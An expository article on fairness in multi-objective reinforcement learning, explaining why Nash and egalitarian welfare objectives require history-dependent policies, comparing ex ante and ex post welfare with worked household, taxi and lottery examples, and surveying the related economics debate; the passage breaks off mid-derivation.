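# History-Dependent Policies for Fair Welfare Objectives in Sequential Decisions

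## Policies, returns and welfare functions

A history-dependent policy is a rule for making a series of decisions in which each choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, not only on the current situation. Such policies become important when one decision-maker acts repeatedly for several people and wants the total benefits to be shared fairly. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of an assistant that does a household's weekly shopping. If the members disagree about dessert, what the assistant should buy today depends partly on whose favourite it bought in earlier weeks, even if the shop and the prices haven't changed.

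Suppose the household has two members, Ruth and Sam. A chocolate cake gives Ruth 3 units of satisfaction and Sam 1; a lemon tart gives Ruth 1 and Sam 3. After a week with cake, a second cake would bring the totals to (6, 2), and a tart would bring them to (4, 4). After a week with tart, a cake would bring the totals to (4, 4), and a second tart would bring them to (2, 6). Someone who wants balanced totals will therefore buy whichever dessert they didn't buy last week. The sum is 8 in every case, so someone who cares only about the sum doesn't need to know what last week's dessert was.

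### Decisions with a reward for each stakeholder

The standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the decision-maker observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Some processes stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $T$. Others run indefinitely, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives each later reward less weight so that the total stays finite.

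In a multi-objective MDP the reward is a vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a) = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. Engineers often use the coordinates for criteria such as cost and travel time. Here each coordinate belongs to a stakeholder, a person or group whom the decisions affect, as in the vaccine distribution problem that Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give as an example. Adding up the rewards of one run gives the return vector

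$$\mathbf{R} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s_t, a_t),$$

whose $i$-th coordinate is stakeholder $i$'s return. (With a finite horizon, $\gamma$ is usually 1 and the return is a plain total.)

A policy is the rule that picks the actions. Policies differ in the information they use:

- A stationary policy uses the current state alone, possibly with some randomness: toss a coin between cake and tart every week.
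- A time-dependent policy uses the state and the step number: cake in odd weeks, tart in even weeks.
- A history-dependent policy may use the whole past: buy the favourite of whoever has the lower total.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a time-dependent policy as a function from pairs of observation and time to actions, and a history-dependent policy as a function from finite sequences of observations to actions. Terminology varies in other papers. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) calls policies "static" if they do not depend on time and "dynamic" if they do. Mandal and Gan use "non-stationary" for a list of rules, one per step, while Fan and colleagues use the same word for a policy that keeps track of accumulated rewards.

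An example from Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, shows how a policy can benefit from depending on time. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left. A ride within A or within B takes one interval and earns one unit for that neighbourhood. Driving between them takes one interval and earns nothing. The best achievable totals for A and B are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). To reach (1, 1), the taxi must serve a ride in A, drive to B and serve a ride there. No deterministic stationary policy can do this, because it requires two different actions in state A. A stationary policy that serves in A with probability $q$ serves once and then drives to B with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4, whereas a policy that follows a fixed schedule does so every time.

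The odd-and-even timetable works because nothing in the example is random. If the shop sometimes runs out of tart, following the timetable can leave the purchases unbalanced, and the assistant needs a record of what it bought to correct this.

### Welfare functions

To compare return vectors, the decision-maker needs a welfare function $W$, which turns each vector into one number. Three are standard.

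Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the returns. It measures efficiency but not how the returns are distributed. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that it ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50). Weighting the stakeholders unequally does not fix this. In the taxi example, no weights rank (1, 1) first, because the weight on A would have to be both below one third and above one half.

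Egalitarian welfare is the smallest return. A common refinement, the leximin ordering, breaks ties by comparing the second smallest return, then the third, and so on.

Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or the $n$-th root of that product, which is their geometric mean. Maximising Nash welfare in a single run is equivalent to maximising $\sum_i \log R_i$, because the logarithm turns a product into a sum. A small extra reward to someone with return $R_i$ raises this sum in proportion to $1/R_i$, so it matters more when that person has little. The product is zero if any return is zero, and it has no sensible meaning if returns are negative. Fan and colleagues therefore add a small positive constant to each return inside the logarithm in their experiments.

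Rescaling one stakeholder's rewards never changes how Nash welfare ranks policies. Fan and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent collects gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, the agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent kept collecting roughly the same mix. Mandal and Gan prove that, up to an increasing transformation, Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies four axioms they propose for expected returns. The result depends mainly on one axiom, which says that only the ratio of each person's returns under two policies matters when comparing them. Somebody who thinks absolute levels matter, for instance because one stakeholder is close to destitution, has a reason to reject that axiom and with it the uniqueness result. Mandal and Gan also show, without relying on the axioms, that the policy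 with the highest Nash welfare gives every stakeholder at least $1/n$ of what he or she would expect under the policy that maximises the minimum.

All three functions belong to one family, the power means:

$$W_p(\mathbf{R}) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n R_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the average, which ranks vectors in the same order as the sum. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $p$ goes to $-\infty$. In work on networks and resource allocation, the same family usually appears as alpha-fairness, the sum of $u(R_i) = R_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, with the logarithm at $\alpha = 1$. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) converts alpha-fairness back into the units of the returns by applying the inverse of $u$ to the average of the $u(R_i)$, which gives the power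 mean with $p = 1 - \alpha$.

The choice of $p$ can decide everything. Each of the three vectors below comes first under some member of the family:

| Return vector | Average ($p=1$) | Nash ($p \to 0$) | $p=-1$ | Minimum ($p \to -\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 12) | 6.5 | 3.46 | 1.85 | 1 |
| (3, 9) | 6 | 5.20 | 4.5 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The equal vector scores higher than (3, 9) only once $p$ falls a little below $-2$. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, find that optimal policies are also sensitive to $p$, so they compute a small portfolio that contains a near-optimal policy for every $p$ up to 1.

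Generalised Gini welfare is another function that appears often in the learning literature. It sorts the returns from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum in which the smallest return gets the largest weight.

### The transfer principle and concavity

The transfer principle, which goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, distinguishes the balanced functions from the plain sum. It requires welfare to rise when some reward is moved from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, in an amount smaller than the gap between them.

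How much the transfer principle rules out depends on its wording. Endriss requires only that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not reduce welfare, and the sum satisfies this because it stays the same. Fan and colleagues require a strict increase, which excludes both the sum and the minimum. For example, moving a unit from the third person to the second in (1, 4, 8) gives (1, 5, 7), and the smallest return is still 1. Leximin does rank the new vector higher. According to *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024), any welfare function that satisfies the transfer principle and a set of older axioms from Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman must rank vectors the same way as a sum of logarithms or powers. This is the best argument for using the power means as the default family, though it depends on the older axioms being sound.

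Concavity expresses this preference for balance mathematically. A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of its values at those points. Transferring one unit from the second person to the first turns (2, 6) into (3, 5), which is three quarters of (2, 6) plus one quarter of its mirror image (6, 2). If $W$ is symmetric between the stakeholders, (2, 6) and (6, 2) have the same welfare, so concavity guarantees that (3, 5) has at least as much. Concavity is not enough without this symmetry. For example, the weighted sum $2R_1 + R_2$ is linear and therefore concave, but it falls whenever reward moves from the first person to the second. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) recounts a sharper result, proved by Anthony Atkinson in 1970, for welfare functions that add up one term $U(R_i)$ per person. These functions satisfy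 the transfer principle exactly when $U$ is increasing and concave.

### Why a weighted sum needs no memory

Suppose that welfare is a weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{R}$ and that the run is part-way through. The stakeholders have already received the vector $\mathbf{c}$. Write $\mathbf{X}_a$ for the rewards still to come if the decision-maker takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The expected welfare of the whole run is

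$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{X}_a)] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{X}_a].$$

The past enters only through $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c}$, which is the same for every action and so does not affect how they compare. In the household, if Ruth has weight 2 and Sam has weight 1, cake adds 7 and tart adds 5. After a week with cake, the totals are 14 for cake and 12 for tart. After a week with tart, they are 12 and 10, so cake leads by 2 in both cases.

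Since only the future matters, a planner can work backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the largest expected weighted reward obtainable from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, with $V_T = 0$. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation, the basis of most planning and learning algorithms for MDPs. It needs only one value for each state and step, without tracking the rewards anyone has already received. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain that a weighted sum distributes over addition, so replacing each reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ with $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ turns the multi-objective problem into a single-objective one.

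With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, the planner can also ignore the step number. Future rewards enter as $\gamma^t \mathbf{X}_a$, and $\gamma^t$ scales every option equally, so some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in that setting. With a finite horizon, the step number can still matter, even for a weighted sum. For example, an assistant might reasonably buy a five-kilo sack of flour early on, but should not do so with one week left.

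The argument relies on a property that Endriss's notes call zero independence. A ranking of vectors is zero independent if adding the same vector to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. If the added vector represents rewards already received, this means that past rewards are irrelevant to the comparison. The sum is zero independent, but Nash welfare and the minimum are not. Under mild technical conditions, the sum is the only ranking that combines zero independence with equal treatment, respect for unanimous preferences, indifference to unaffected people and the (weak) transfer principle. A decision-maker who accepts those other axioms and wants more balance than the sum provides therefore has to take past rewards into account.

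One can defend zero independence as a fairness requirement. Endriss motivates it by noting that people may arrive at a deal with very different levels of utility, and that it may then make more sense to judge their gains than their final levels. This seems reasonable when the decision-maker had nothing to do with the earlier differences, but it is much less persuasive when the decision-maker caused them, as when the same assistant bought all the earlier desserts.

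### The step that fails for a product or a minimum

Consider a single run with no randomness left in it. (With chance, one must also decide whether to apply $W$ to expected returns or to the returns that actually result, and the need for memory depends on that choice.) For two stakeholders and Nash welfare, the final product is

$$(c_1 + x_1)(c_2 + x_2) = c_1 c_2 + c_2 x_1 + c_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2.$$

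The term $c_1 c_2$ is a constant and drops out as before, but the two middle terms remain. Sam's future reward $x_2$ is multiplied by $c_1$, Ruth's past total, so a reward to Sam is worth more when Ruth has already received more. After a week with cake, $\mathbf{c} = (3, 1)$ and the products are 12 for another cake and 16 for a tart. After a week with tart, they are 16 for a cake and 12 for another tart.

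For the minimum,

$$\min(c_1 + x_1,\; c_2 + x_2) = c_1 + \min\big(x_1,\; x_2 + (c_2 - c_1)\big).$$

Whatever both have received in common cancels, but the gap $c_2 - c_1$ remains inside the comparison.

The Bellman equation assumes that each state has a best future regardless of the past, but here the best future depends on the rewards already received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which the standard calculation picks the wrong action. The totals so far are (10, 0), and the last action adds either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, (5, 5) is better under both the minimum (5 against 0) and the product (25 against 0). Over the whole run, however, adding (0, 10) gives (10, 10) and adding (5, 5) gives (15, 5), so (0, 10) is better under both the minimum (10 against 5) and the product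 (100 against 75). The order also reverses under the measure used in the paper, generalised Gini welfare with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

The welfare function can determine whether the best action depends on past rewards. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, two runs reach the same state with reward totals of (5, 0) and (3, 3), and the available actions add (4, 4) or (0, 5). If welfare is the minimum of the final totals, the first run should take (0, 5) and the second (4, 4). If welfare is their product, both runs should take (4, 4), which gives 36 rather than 25 in the first run and 49 rather than 24 in the second.

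With discounting, the final vector is $\mathbf{c} + \gamma^t \mathbf{x}$, and $\gamma^t$ no longer factors out because it scales the future rewards but not the accumulated ones. The best action can then depend on the step number, even when the state and accumulated rewards are the same. A planner using Bellman's method therefore has to include both the accumulated rewards and the step number in the state.

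## Fairness of expected outcomes and fairness of actual outcomes

Suppose the assistant buys only one dessert all year and tosses a fair coin to choose between cake and tart. Before the toss, Ruth and Sam can each expect 2 units of satisfaction. Afterwards, one has 3 and the other has 1. The decision-maker can apply the welfare function to the equal expectations or to the unequal results, and the two scores differ.

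Ex ante welfare, $W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}])$, is the welfare of the expected return vector. Ex post welfare, $\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{R})]$, is the expected welfare of the return vector that actually results. With the geometric mean as $W$, the coin toss has an ex ante welfare of 2 and an ex post welfare of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" come from economics. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from the rewards it collects, researchers call ex ante welfare the scalarised expected return (SER) and ex post welfare the expected scalarised return (ESR).

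### Why ex post welfare is never higher

If $W$ is a weighted sum, the two quantities are equal, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If $W$ is concave, Jensen's inequality says that

$$\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{R})] \le W(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]).$$

To prove it, write $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]$. The graph of a concave function lies on or below its tangent plane at any point inside its domain, so there is a vector $\mathbf{g}$ such that, for every $\mathbf{x}$,

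$$W(\mathbf{x}) \le W(\boldsymbol{\mu}) + \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

(The minimum has a kink where the returns are equal. Several planes touch the graph there, and any of them works.) Replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{R}$ and taking expectations on both sides turns the last term into $\mathbf{g} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) = 0$, which leaves the inequality.

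Not every risk opens a gap. The geometric mean doubles when all returns double, so a risk that both people share equally costs nothing. If a coin gives both people 1 or both people 9, the average of the geometric means is 5, and so is the geometric mean of the expected returns. The sum of logarithms behaves differently, and so does the plain product, which is not a concave function at all:

| Ex post measure | (4, 4) for certain | (1, 1) or (9, 9), equal chances |
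|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of logarithms | log 16 | log 9 |
| Product | 16 | 41 |

The three measures always rank options in the same order for a single known outcome or for ex ante welfare. They can disagree for ex post welfare, as they do here, so the instruction "maximise expected Nash welfare" is incomplete without a choice of measure.

### Three actions with different winners

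*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the two criteria favor different choices. The decision-maker chooses once among three actions, whose returns to two stakeholders are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the stakeholders' returns.

| Choice | Expected returns | Ex ante welfare | Ex post welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
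| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| (1, 9) | (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Fair coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

The fair coin is the ex ante optimum. Any mixture of the three actions gives expected returns that add up to at most 10, so their product is at most 25. Only (5, 5) reaches 25, and the only way to get it is to choose each extreme action half the time.

The ex post optimum is (4, 4). A mixture's ex post welfare is an average of log 9, log 16 and log 9, so no mixture can do better than the best single action.

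A weighted sum never picks (4, 4). If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the three actions score $1 + 8w$, 4 and $9 - 8w$. The first and last scores add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more.

### A form that contains both

Kim, Suh and colleagues place both criteria inside one formula:

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big).$$

The function $F$ turns the return vector of a single run into one or more scores. The expectation averages each score over the possible runs, and $G$ combines the averages into one number.

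| $F$ | $G$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | weighted sum |
| linear | concave | ex ante welfare |
| nonlinear | linear | ex post welfare |
| nonlinear | concave | a combination of the two |

When $G$ is linear, one can add up the scores within each run before averaging, so a single score is enough. When $G$ is concave, one has to average each score separately before applying $G$, because $G$ gives more weight to whichever average is lower.

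The combination in the last row of the table has practical uses. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot with movement in each of two perpendicular directions as separate objectives. They chose an $F$ that rewards concentrating on one direction within a run, and a $G$ that rewards balance between the two directions' averages across runs. The resulting policy moved in one direction in each run and varied the direction from run to run. A similar policy would make sense for stakeholders who gain little from partial help, such as patients who need a complete course of treatment.

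The paper also defines a family of objectives that runs from ex post to ex ante welfare as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Apart from constants, $F$ raises each return to the power $\alpha$ (or takes its logarithm when $\alpha = 0$), and $G$ raises the averages to the power $1 - \alpha$ (or takes their logarithms when $\alpha = 1$) and adds them up. In the three-action example, the best choice switches from (4, 4) to the coin at $\alpha = 1/2$, because $F$ is then the square root and the average of $\sqrt{9}$ and $\sqrt{1}$ equals $\sqrt{4}$.

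Kim and colleagues tested the family in a simulation where a taxi serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 runs, the policy trained for ex post welfare served both groups every time. The policy trained for ex ante welfare served only one group in each run, though not always the same one. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave a mixture of balanced and one-sided runs. In a navigation task with three goals, training for ex ante welfare gave higher average returns than training for ex post welfare, but the returns varied much more between runs.

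### The dispute over fair chances

Economists and philosophers have argued about the same choice since the 1950s. Instead of returns, they usually write about utilities, numbers that measure how well off each person is. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. The first is that every individual, and also society, ranks gambles by expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number and comparing the averages. The second is that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is.

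*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates an example that Peter Diamond used in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, Ann and Bob. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The sum of expected utilities is 1 either way, so society is indifferent under Harsanyi's theorem. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a fair chance, and he concluded that society should not have to rank gambles by expected utility.

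The example also counts against ex post welfare. If $W$ treats the two citizens alike, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same welfare, and tossing a coin between them doesn't change expected welfare. Ex ante welfare is higher for the coin toss, because its expected outcome, (0.5, 0.5), is more equal than (1, 0). Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, say that economists now usually read Diamond's example as a conflict between two kinds of egalitarianism.

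A supporter of ex post welfare could agree to break ties by lot, which would satisfy Diamond in this case. But the criteria can rank two options in opposite orders. Mongin and Pivato describe an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which the choice is between (3, 1) for certain and a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The coin toss equalises the expected returns at (2, 2). The certain option gives a more equal result than either outcome of the toss, so its ex post welfare is higher and there is no tie to break.

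Mongin and Pivato set out two replies that Harsanyi (1975) made to Diamond in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*. One was that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called these standards "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example tests whether the standards are right for society.

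Harsanyi's other reply was that chance had already determined Ann's and Bob's places in life, through what he called a "great biological lottery", and he saw no reason why a lottery run by officials should be fairer. To support this, he imagined a policy of redistributing genes at random, which few people would think morally better than leaving genes as they are. The reply depends on counting Bob's chance of having been born as Ann as a chance for Bob. Someone who thinks fairness is owed to people who already exist, with claims on a particular good, can reject that step.

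Epstein and Segal reject the reply on other grounds. Their axiom requires randomising only when society is otherwise indifferent between two options and the individuals disagree about them, so it need not imply that genes should be shuffled. They prove that this preference for randomising, together with some standard axioms and a symmetry condition, makes social welfare a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two people, the Nash product is one such function. They also mention that lotteries protect people against "partiality and oppression", a benefit unrelated to equal chances. The phrase comes from the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly for this reason.

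### What each criterion gives up

In the three-action example, ex post welfare selects the compromise, even though each stakeholder expects only 4 from it and 5 from the coin. Mongin and Pivato note this kind of conflict with unanimous preferences and cite Roger Myerson as an early source. Ex ante welfare has the opposite problem. It ranks the coin first, but both possible results of the toss are worse than (4, 4) by the decision-maker's own measure (log 9 against log 16).

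*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009 working paper, published 2010) regards the ex ante problem as a failure of rationality. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will help either the tropics or the high latitudes and badly hurt the other. If each region's expected welfare is no lower than before, the change counts as harmless under ex ante welfare, although everyone knows the result will be terrible. He argues that an adviser who shared the decision-maker's values and knew which scenario was coming would recommend preventing the change in either case. The decision-maker can work this out without knowing the scenario, and so should follow the advice.

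Diamond's supporters can answer that the coin toss has a value that the final returns leave out. Fleurbaey replies that the returns are then incomplete, and that (4, 0) after a fair lottery should be given different numbers from (4, 0) without one. Part of the dispute is then about how much a fair chance is worth. In the three-action example, it would have to be worth about 0.66 units to each stakeholder for the coin to match the compromise, since $9.66 \times 1.66$ is about 16. Someone who finds that figure plausible can choose the coin and still use ex post welfare.

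Fleurbaey also criticises the usual ex post formula, the expected sum of a concave function of each person's utility. In the earlier choice between (4, 4) for certain and a coin flip that gives both people 1 or both people 9, neither option creates inequality, and both people have higher expected utility from the coin flip. The expected sum of logarithms still ranks the certain option higher, which imposes more caution than the people themselves want.

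His solution is to convert each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, the amount which, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. For the sum of logarithms, this amount is the geometric mean. The decision-maker then maximises its expected value. Fleurbaey proves that, for continuous rankings, only criteria of this form satisfy three requirements:

- If one option leads to a better result in every possible case, it ranks higher.
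- If everyone shares the same fate in every case, society follows their common expected utility.
- If there is no risk, society prefers an option that is better for everyone.

This is a good reason to use the geometric mean, or another power mean, rather than the sum of logarithms when actual returns count. But this approach still ranks Diamond's coin toss as equal to giving the good to Ann. It also makes a policy for one group harder to evaluate in isolation, because the value of helping people alive today can depend on how well past generations lived.

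Another proposal, which Mongin and Pivato trace to Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin, is to take a weighted average of ex ante and ex post welfare. This average can rank Diamond's coin above giving the good to Ann, and can rank highest a coin that gives the good to both citizens or to neither. Fleurbaey objects that the average combines the faults of its two parts. With the geometric mean, the coin in the three-action example scores 5 ex ante and 3 ex post, while the compromise scores 4 on both measures. The decision-maker therefore chooses the coin if ex ante welfare has more than half the weight, although the result is worse whichever way it lands, and chooses the compromise if ex ante welfare has less than half, although both people expect less from it.

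### Judging before or after the uncertainty resolves

Suppose a coin toss determines how Ruth and Sam are treated. On heads, Ruth gets 8 units and Sam gets 2, whatever the assistant does. On tails, the assistant has 10 units to divide between them. An assistant that maximises Nash welfare after the toss will divide the 10 units equally, so the expected returns are 6.5 for Ruth and 3.5 for Sam. An assistant that commits to a division before the toss, to maximise the Nash welfare of the expected returns, will promise Sam 8 of the 10 units, so each person's expected return is 5. The expected total is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer deciding before or after the toss.

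Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves two theorems about rules that choose one allocation of utility from a set of possible ones. The first shows that a rule must be utilitarian if it never picks an allocation when another is better for everyone, and if it satisfies linearity, which requires that everyone's expected utility be the same whether the decision is made early or late. The second uses a weaker condition, concavity, which requires only that nobody loses, in expectation, from an early decision. If the rule's choice also stays the same when rejected options are removed, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule keeps people's utilities equal or in fixed proportions. Nash welfare fails even concavity, since Ruth expects 6.5 if the assistant waits and 5 if it commits early. Anyone who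 uses Nash welfare under uncertainty therefore has to specify when it is applied.

### Many runs or one run that counts

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give the usual practical advice to use ex ante welfare when a policy will run many times and the balance over all the runs matters, and ex post welfare for tasks where the balance within each run matters.

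The law of large numbers supports this advice. Suppose that the same two stakeholders go through the three-action choice repeatedly, with a new coin toss each time, and measure welfare by the geometric mean of their average returns. After one run, the coin has an expected welfare of 3, against 4 for the compromise. Over two runs, the averages are (5, 5) half the time and one of the extremes otherwise, so the coin draws level at 4. Over four runs it reaches about 4.54, and with more runs it approaches 5, its ex ante welfare. (Taking turns between the extremes would reach 5 after only two runs, if the decision-maker could remember the previous one.)

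The argument requires the same people to take part in every run. A hospital may apply one policy to thousands of pairs of patients, but each patient goes through it only once, and another patient's good result next week does not compensate someone who lost out today. Later returns must also be able to make up for earlier ones. For example, a large meal tomorrow can make up for a small one today, unless the person starves to death before then.

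Fan and colleagues chose ex post welfare because they did not want to call a policy fair if it is fair only on average across runs. They compare a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The coin toss has an ex ante Nash welfare of 0.5, but in every run one user gets nothing, so Nash welfare is zero.

Fairness within a single run also matters for rare disasters. Adler and Sanchirico observe that judging policies by ex post rather than ex ante welfare typically directs more resources to preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but end up severely harming a few. They favour the ex post view: "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects."

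In the household, the answer depends on what counts as a run. If each week's dessert is a separate run, a coin toss always gives an unequal result, and its ex post welfare is 1.73, compared with an ex ante welfare of 2. If the run is a year of 52 independent tosses, Ruth and Sam each expect a total of 104, and Ruth's actual total will usually be within about 7 of that. The expected geometric mean of the two totals is then roughly 103.75, so the choice between ex ante and ex post welfare hardly affects the coin's score.

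## Why randomisation can replace memory when expected returns count

Suppose the shop picked last week's dessert at random and the assistant picks this week's. An assistant that remembers last week can buy the other dessert, so Ruth and Sam each end up with 4. An assistant that has forgotten last week and tosses a coin will leave them with (6, 2), (4, 4) or (2, 6), but each still has an expected total of 4. Ex ante welfare depends only on the expected totals, so it is the same for both assistants.

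This also holds beyond the household. In any infinite-horizon MDP with a fixed starting distribution and one discount factor for everybody, for every policy with memory there is a randomised stationary policy with the same expected return vector.

### How to build the memoryless counterpart

Take any policy, however it uses the past, and let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

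$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These numbers together form the policy's occupancy measure. They fix the expected returns, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}] = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, \mathbf{r}(s,a).$$

The numbers must also balance. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability that a run starts in $s'$, then

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

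The left side counts visits to $s'$. The right side counts runs that start there and arrivals from the previous step.

We can now define a stationary policy by $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. In each state, it takes each action with the same average discounted frequency as the original policy. In states that the original policy never visits, $\pi$ can choose any action. The balance equations for $\pi$ have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, and $x$ solves them, so $\pi$ has the same occupancy measure as the original policy and therefore the same expected returns.

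The balance equations are linear, and the $x(s,a)$ are never negative and add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Expected returns are a linear function of $x$, so the achievable return vectors form a convex polytope too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the corners of this second polytope belong to deterministic stationary policies. According to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, researchers had believed for more than a decade that stationary policies produce an irregularly shaped set, although work on constrained MDPs had already shown that the set of occupancy measures is convex.

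The common discount factor matters because a stationary lottery may not be able to replace memory without it. Suppose the assistant has one treat to give each week, and Ruth's discount factor is 0.5 while Sam's is 0.9. Giving Ruth the first two treats and Sam all the rest yields a return of 1.5 for Ruth and 8.1 for Sam. A stationary lottery that gives Ruth the same expected return must give her the treat with probability 0.75 every week, which leaves Sam with an expected return of only 2.5.

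With a finite horizon, the same construction works if $x$ has a separate entry for each step, but the resulting policy uses the step number. In the earlier taxi example, where the achievable totals are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the ex ante Nash optimum is to toss a coin in the first interval to decide whether to stay in A for good or drive to B for good. This gives expected totals of (1.5, 1), with a product of 1.5. A stationary rule would have to toss the coin again in every interval spent in A, and the best such rule reaches a product of only about 1.25. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) therefore searches only among policies that use the state and the step number.

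### The weighted sum behind every fair optimum

Let $\mathbf{V}^*$ be the achievable expected return vector with the highest welfare, and let $\mathbf{V}$ be any other achievable vector. Because the set is convex, the decision-maker can also achieve $\mathbf{V}^* + \varepsilon(\mathbf{V} - \mathbf{V}^*)$ for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Moving a little way towards $\mathbf{V}$ cannot raise welfare, so if $W$ is differentiable,

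$$\nabla W(\mathbf{V}^*) \cdot (\mathbf{V} - \mathbf{V}^*) \le 0.$$

In other words, $\mathbf{V}^*$ also maximises the weighted sum whose weights are the gradient of $W$ at $\mathbf{V}^*$. If $W$ is concave, the converse also holds. A vector that maximises the weighted sum given by the gradient of $W$ at that vector has the highest welfare, because the tangent plane there lies on or above the graph of $W$.

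For the sum of logarithms, the weights are $w_i = 1/V^*_i$, and the inequality becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{V_i}{V^*_i} \le n.$$

When returns cannot be negative, no term can exceed $n$. The Nash policy therefore gives every stakeholder at least $1/n$ of the highest return they could expect under any policy. Mandal and Gan's guarantee compares the Nash policy only with the policy that maximises the minimum.

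Lu and colleagues use a two-state example that shows what the weights do. The next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the action, and the discount factor is 1/2. In state 0 the available rewards are (1, 5) and (5, 1). In state 1 they are (10, 1) and (5, 2). A run that starts in state 0 has an expected discounted count of 1.5 visits to state 0 and 0.5 to state 1. If the policy chooses (1, 5) with probability $\lambda$ in state 0, and always chooses (10, 1) in state 1, the expected returns are

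$$(12.5 - 6\lambda,\; 2 + 6\lambda).$$

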